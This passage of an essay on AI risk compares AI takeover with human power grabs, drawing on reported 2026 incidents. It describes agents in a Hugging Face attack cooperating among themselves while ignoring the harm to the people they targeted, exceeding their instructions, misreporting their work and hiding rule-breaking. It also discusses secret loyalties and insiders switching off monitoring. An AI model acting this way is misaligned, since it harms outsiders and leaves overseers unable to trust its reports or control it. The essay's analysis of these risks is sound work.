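The Hugging Face attack is also relevant to how bad an AI ruler would be. Davidson's case that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover starts from the observation that AI models are cooperative and kind. The agents in July did cooperate. Cotra was surprised by how often they helped one another when it did not benefit their own tasks, though they also pressured each other to make sacrifices for the group.

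They showed much less concern for the people whose systems they attacked. Human groups often behave this way too, and loyalty to one's own side is a poor guide to how someone will treat outsiders. An AI that took over might get along very well with its copies and not care what happened to people.

This is weak evidence about an AI's deeper values. OpenAI had instructed these agents to break into software, so hacking was already normal in that setting, and they may not have thought about who would be harmed. Still, Davidson's premise relies on how models behave when training and monitoring encourage them to be nice. The July case is an example of how they behave when they have a strong reason to break the rules and believe they can hide it, and it doesn't support his premise.

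### Have power grabs become more likely?

Nobody reported an AI-enabled coup in these incidents, but that is very weak evidence against the concern, since Davidson and his colleagues were worried about AI far more capable than the models of 2026. A more useful test is whether the conditions they described are getting closer, as they would be if AI could replace a company's researchers, one developer had a long lead, or insiders had much better AI than everyone else.

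Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to substitute for the company's scientists and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Many people might therefore still notice if an executive tried to give a model a secret loyalty. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this protection could weaken sooner for well-defined work, including the alignment training that determines whom a model obeys. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to nearly match the released model's scores on the ten failures, using only about 2,400 examples.

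There is also little sign that any one company pulled far ahead of the others. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and 19 days later Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as "the new leading model". Companies praise their own products, but a developer with an overwhelming lead wouldn't face a credible challenge so soon.

Insiders had a clearer advantage over the public. Anthropic and OpenAI limited some abilities of Mythos and Astra to selected users, and OpenAI also had the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. This falls well short of the exclusive access that Davidson fears, but companies are already deciding who may use the most dangerous abilities while alignment is unsolved. Yudkowsky and Soares call the question of who controls AI moot for superintelligence, but it clearly matters for weaker AI.

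AI agents' misbehaviour in 2026 may have made a coup less attractive for now, because a plotter would risk his life by relying on agents that exceed their instructions and misreport what they have done. But companies have a strong commercial reason to correct these faults, and correcting them would also make the agents more useful to a plotter.

Anthropic's risk report devotes little space to power grabs. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, lists the report's three threats as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Power grabs aren't among them, though the list isn't meant to be complete. The misalignment section does claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include secret loyalties, is low. Judging by the table of contents, the report spends at most a page on that claim and about twelve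 on the claim about unnoticed pervasive misalignment.

### Which topic divides people?

The argument about polarisation depended on people being able to warn about misalignment without accusing anyone. This was easier when the examples were hypothetical AIs that filled the world with paperclips or smiley faces. In 2026, a warning about misalignment often meant criticising a particular company for something its models had done.

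Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about this problem. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They also depend on good working relationships with AI companies. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI was generous with records and access, but no one involved was still neutral about misalignment.

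Companies have meanwhile become comfortable discussing some kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes safeguards against both misuse and misalignment, including monitoring everything an agent does and requiring it to pass an alignment test before anyone uses it inside the company. These two safeguards would also help against an insider, but only if he couldn't switch them off.

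Anthropic's claim about engineered misalignment supports Davidson's view that neutral language helps. A company can publish a claim about whether anyone has tampered with its models even if it would never publish a chapter on whether its chief executive might stage a coup.

### Where people now stand

Yudkowsky and Soares still put misalignment first. The incidents of 2026 fit what they expected, since developers repeatedly got behaviour they hadn't wanted. But their argument is about superintelligence, and a year of well-behaved agents wouldn't have refuted it. The incidents therefore support their ranking less than they may seem to, although they make the worry behind it harder to dismiss as science fiction.

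Cotra's view is based more on current systems. She called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and feared it might be the last clear one, because later groups of agents could hide better and companies could cover up the problem. Her argument gives even people with no firm opinion about superintelligence a reason to work urgently on misalignment.

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought consider power grabs about as important as AI takeover. Their case depends partly on alignment being fairly easy, and Davidson had expected only small hiccups. An attack by 700 agents seems more serious than that. In the example where people had a 20% chance of taking over the world with aligned AI, human takeover was more likely than AI takeover only if alignment had more than about an 83% chance of success. Someone who started at 95% would need to become only moderately more pessimistic to reverse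 the ranking.

That wouldn't necessarily change which problem they should work on. Forethought's argument also relies on how few people study power grabs, and the incidents probably drew even more attention to misalignment.

Dario Amodei, who was warning about military uses of AI in 2015, now runs Anthropic and discusses several risks together. According to Axios, he warned about the human risks in an early 2026 essay on the imminent dangers of AI. By September, Rai reports, he and Sam Altman were among the industry leaders calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. More time could help with both misalignment and misuse, but slowing down wouldn't determine who controls the systems companies already have.
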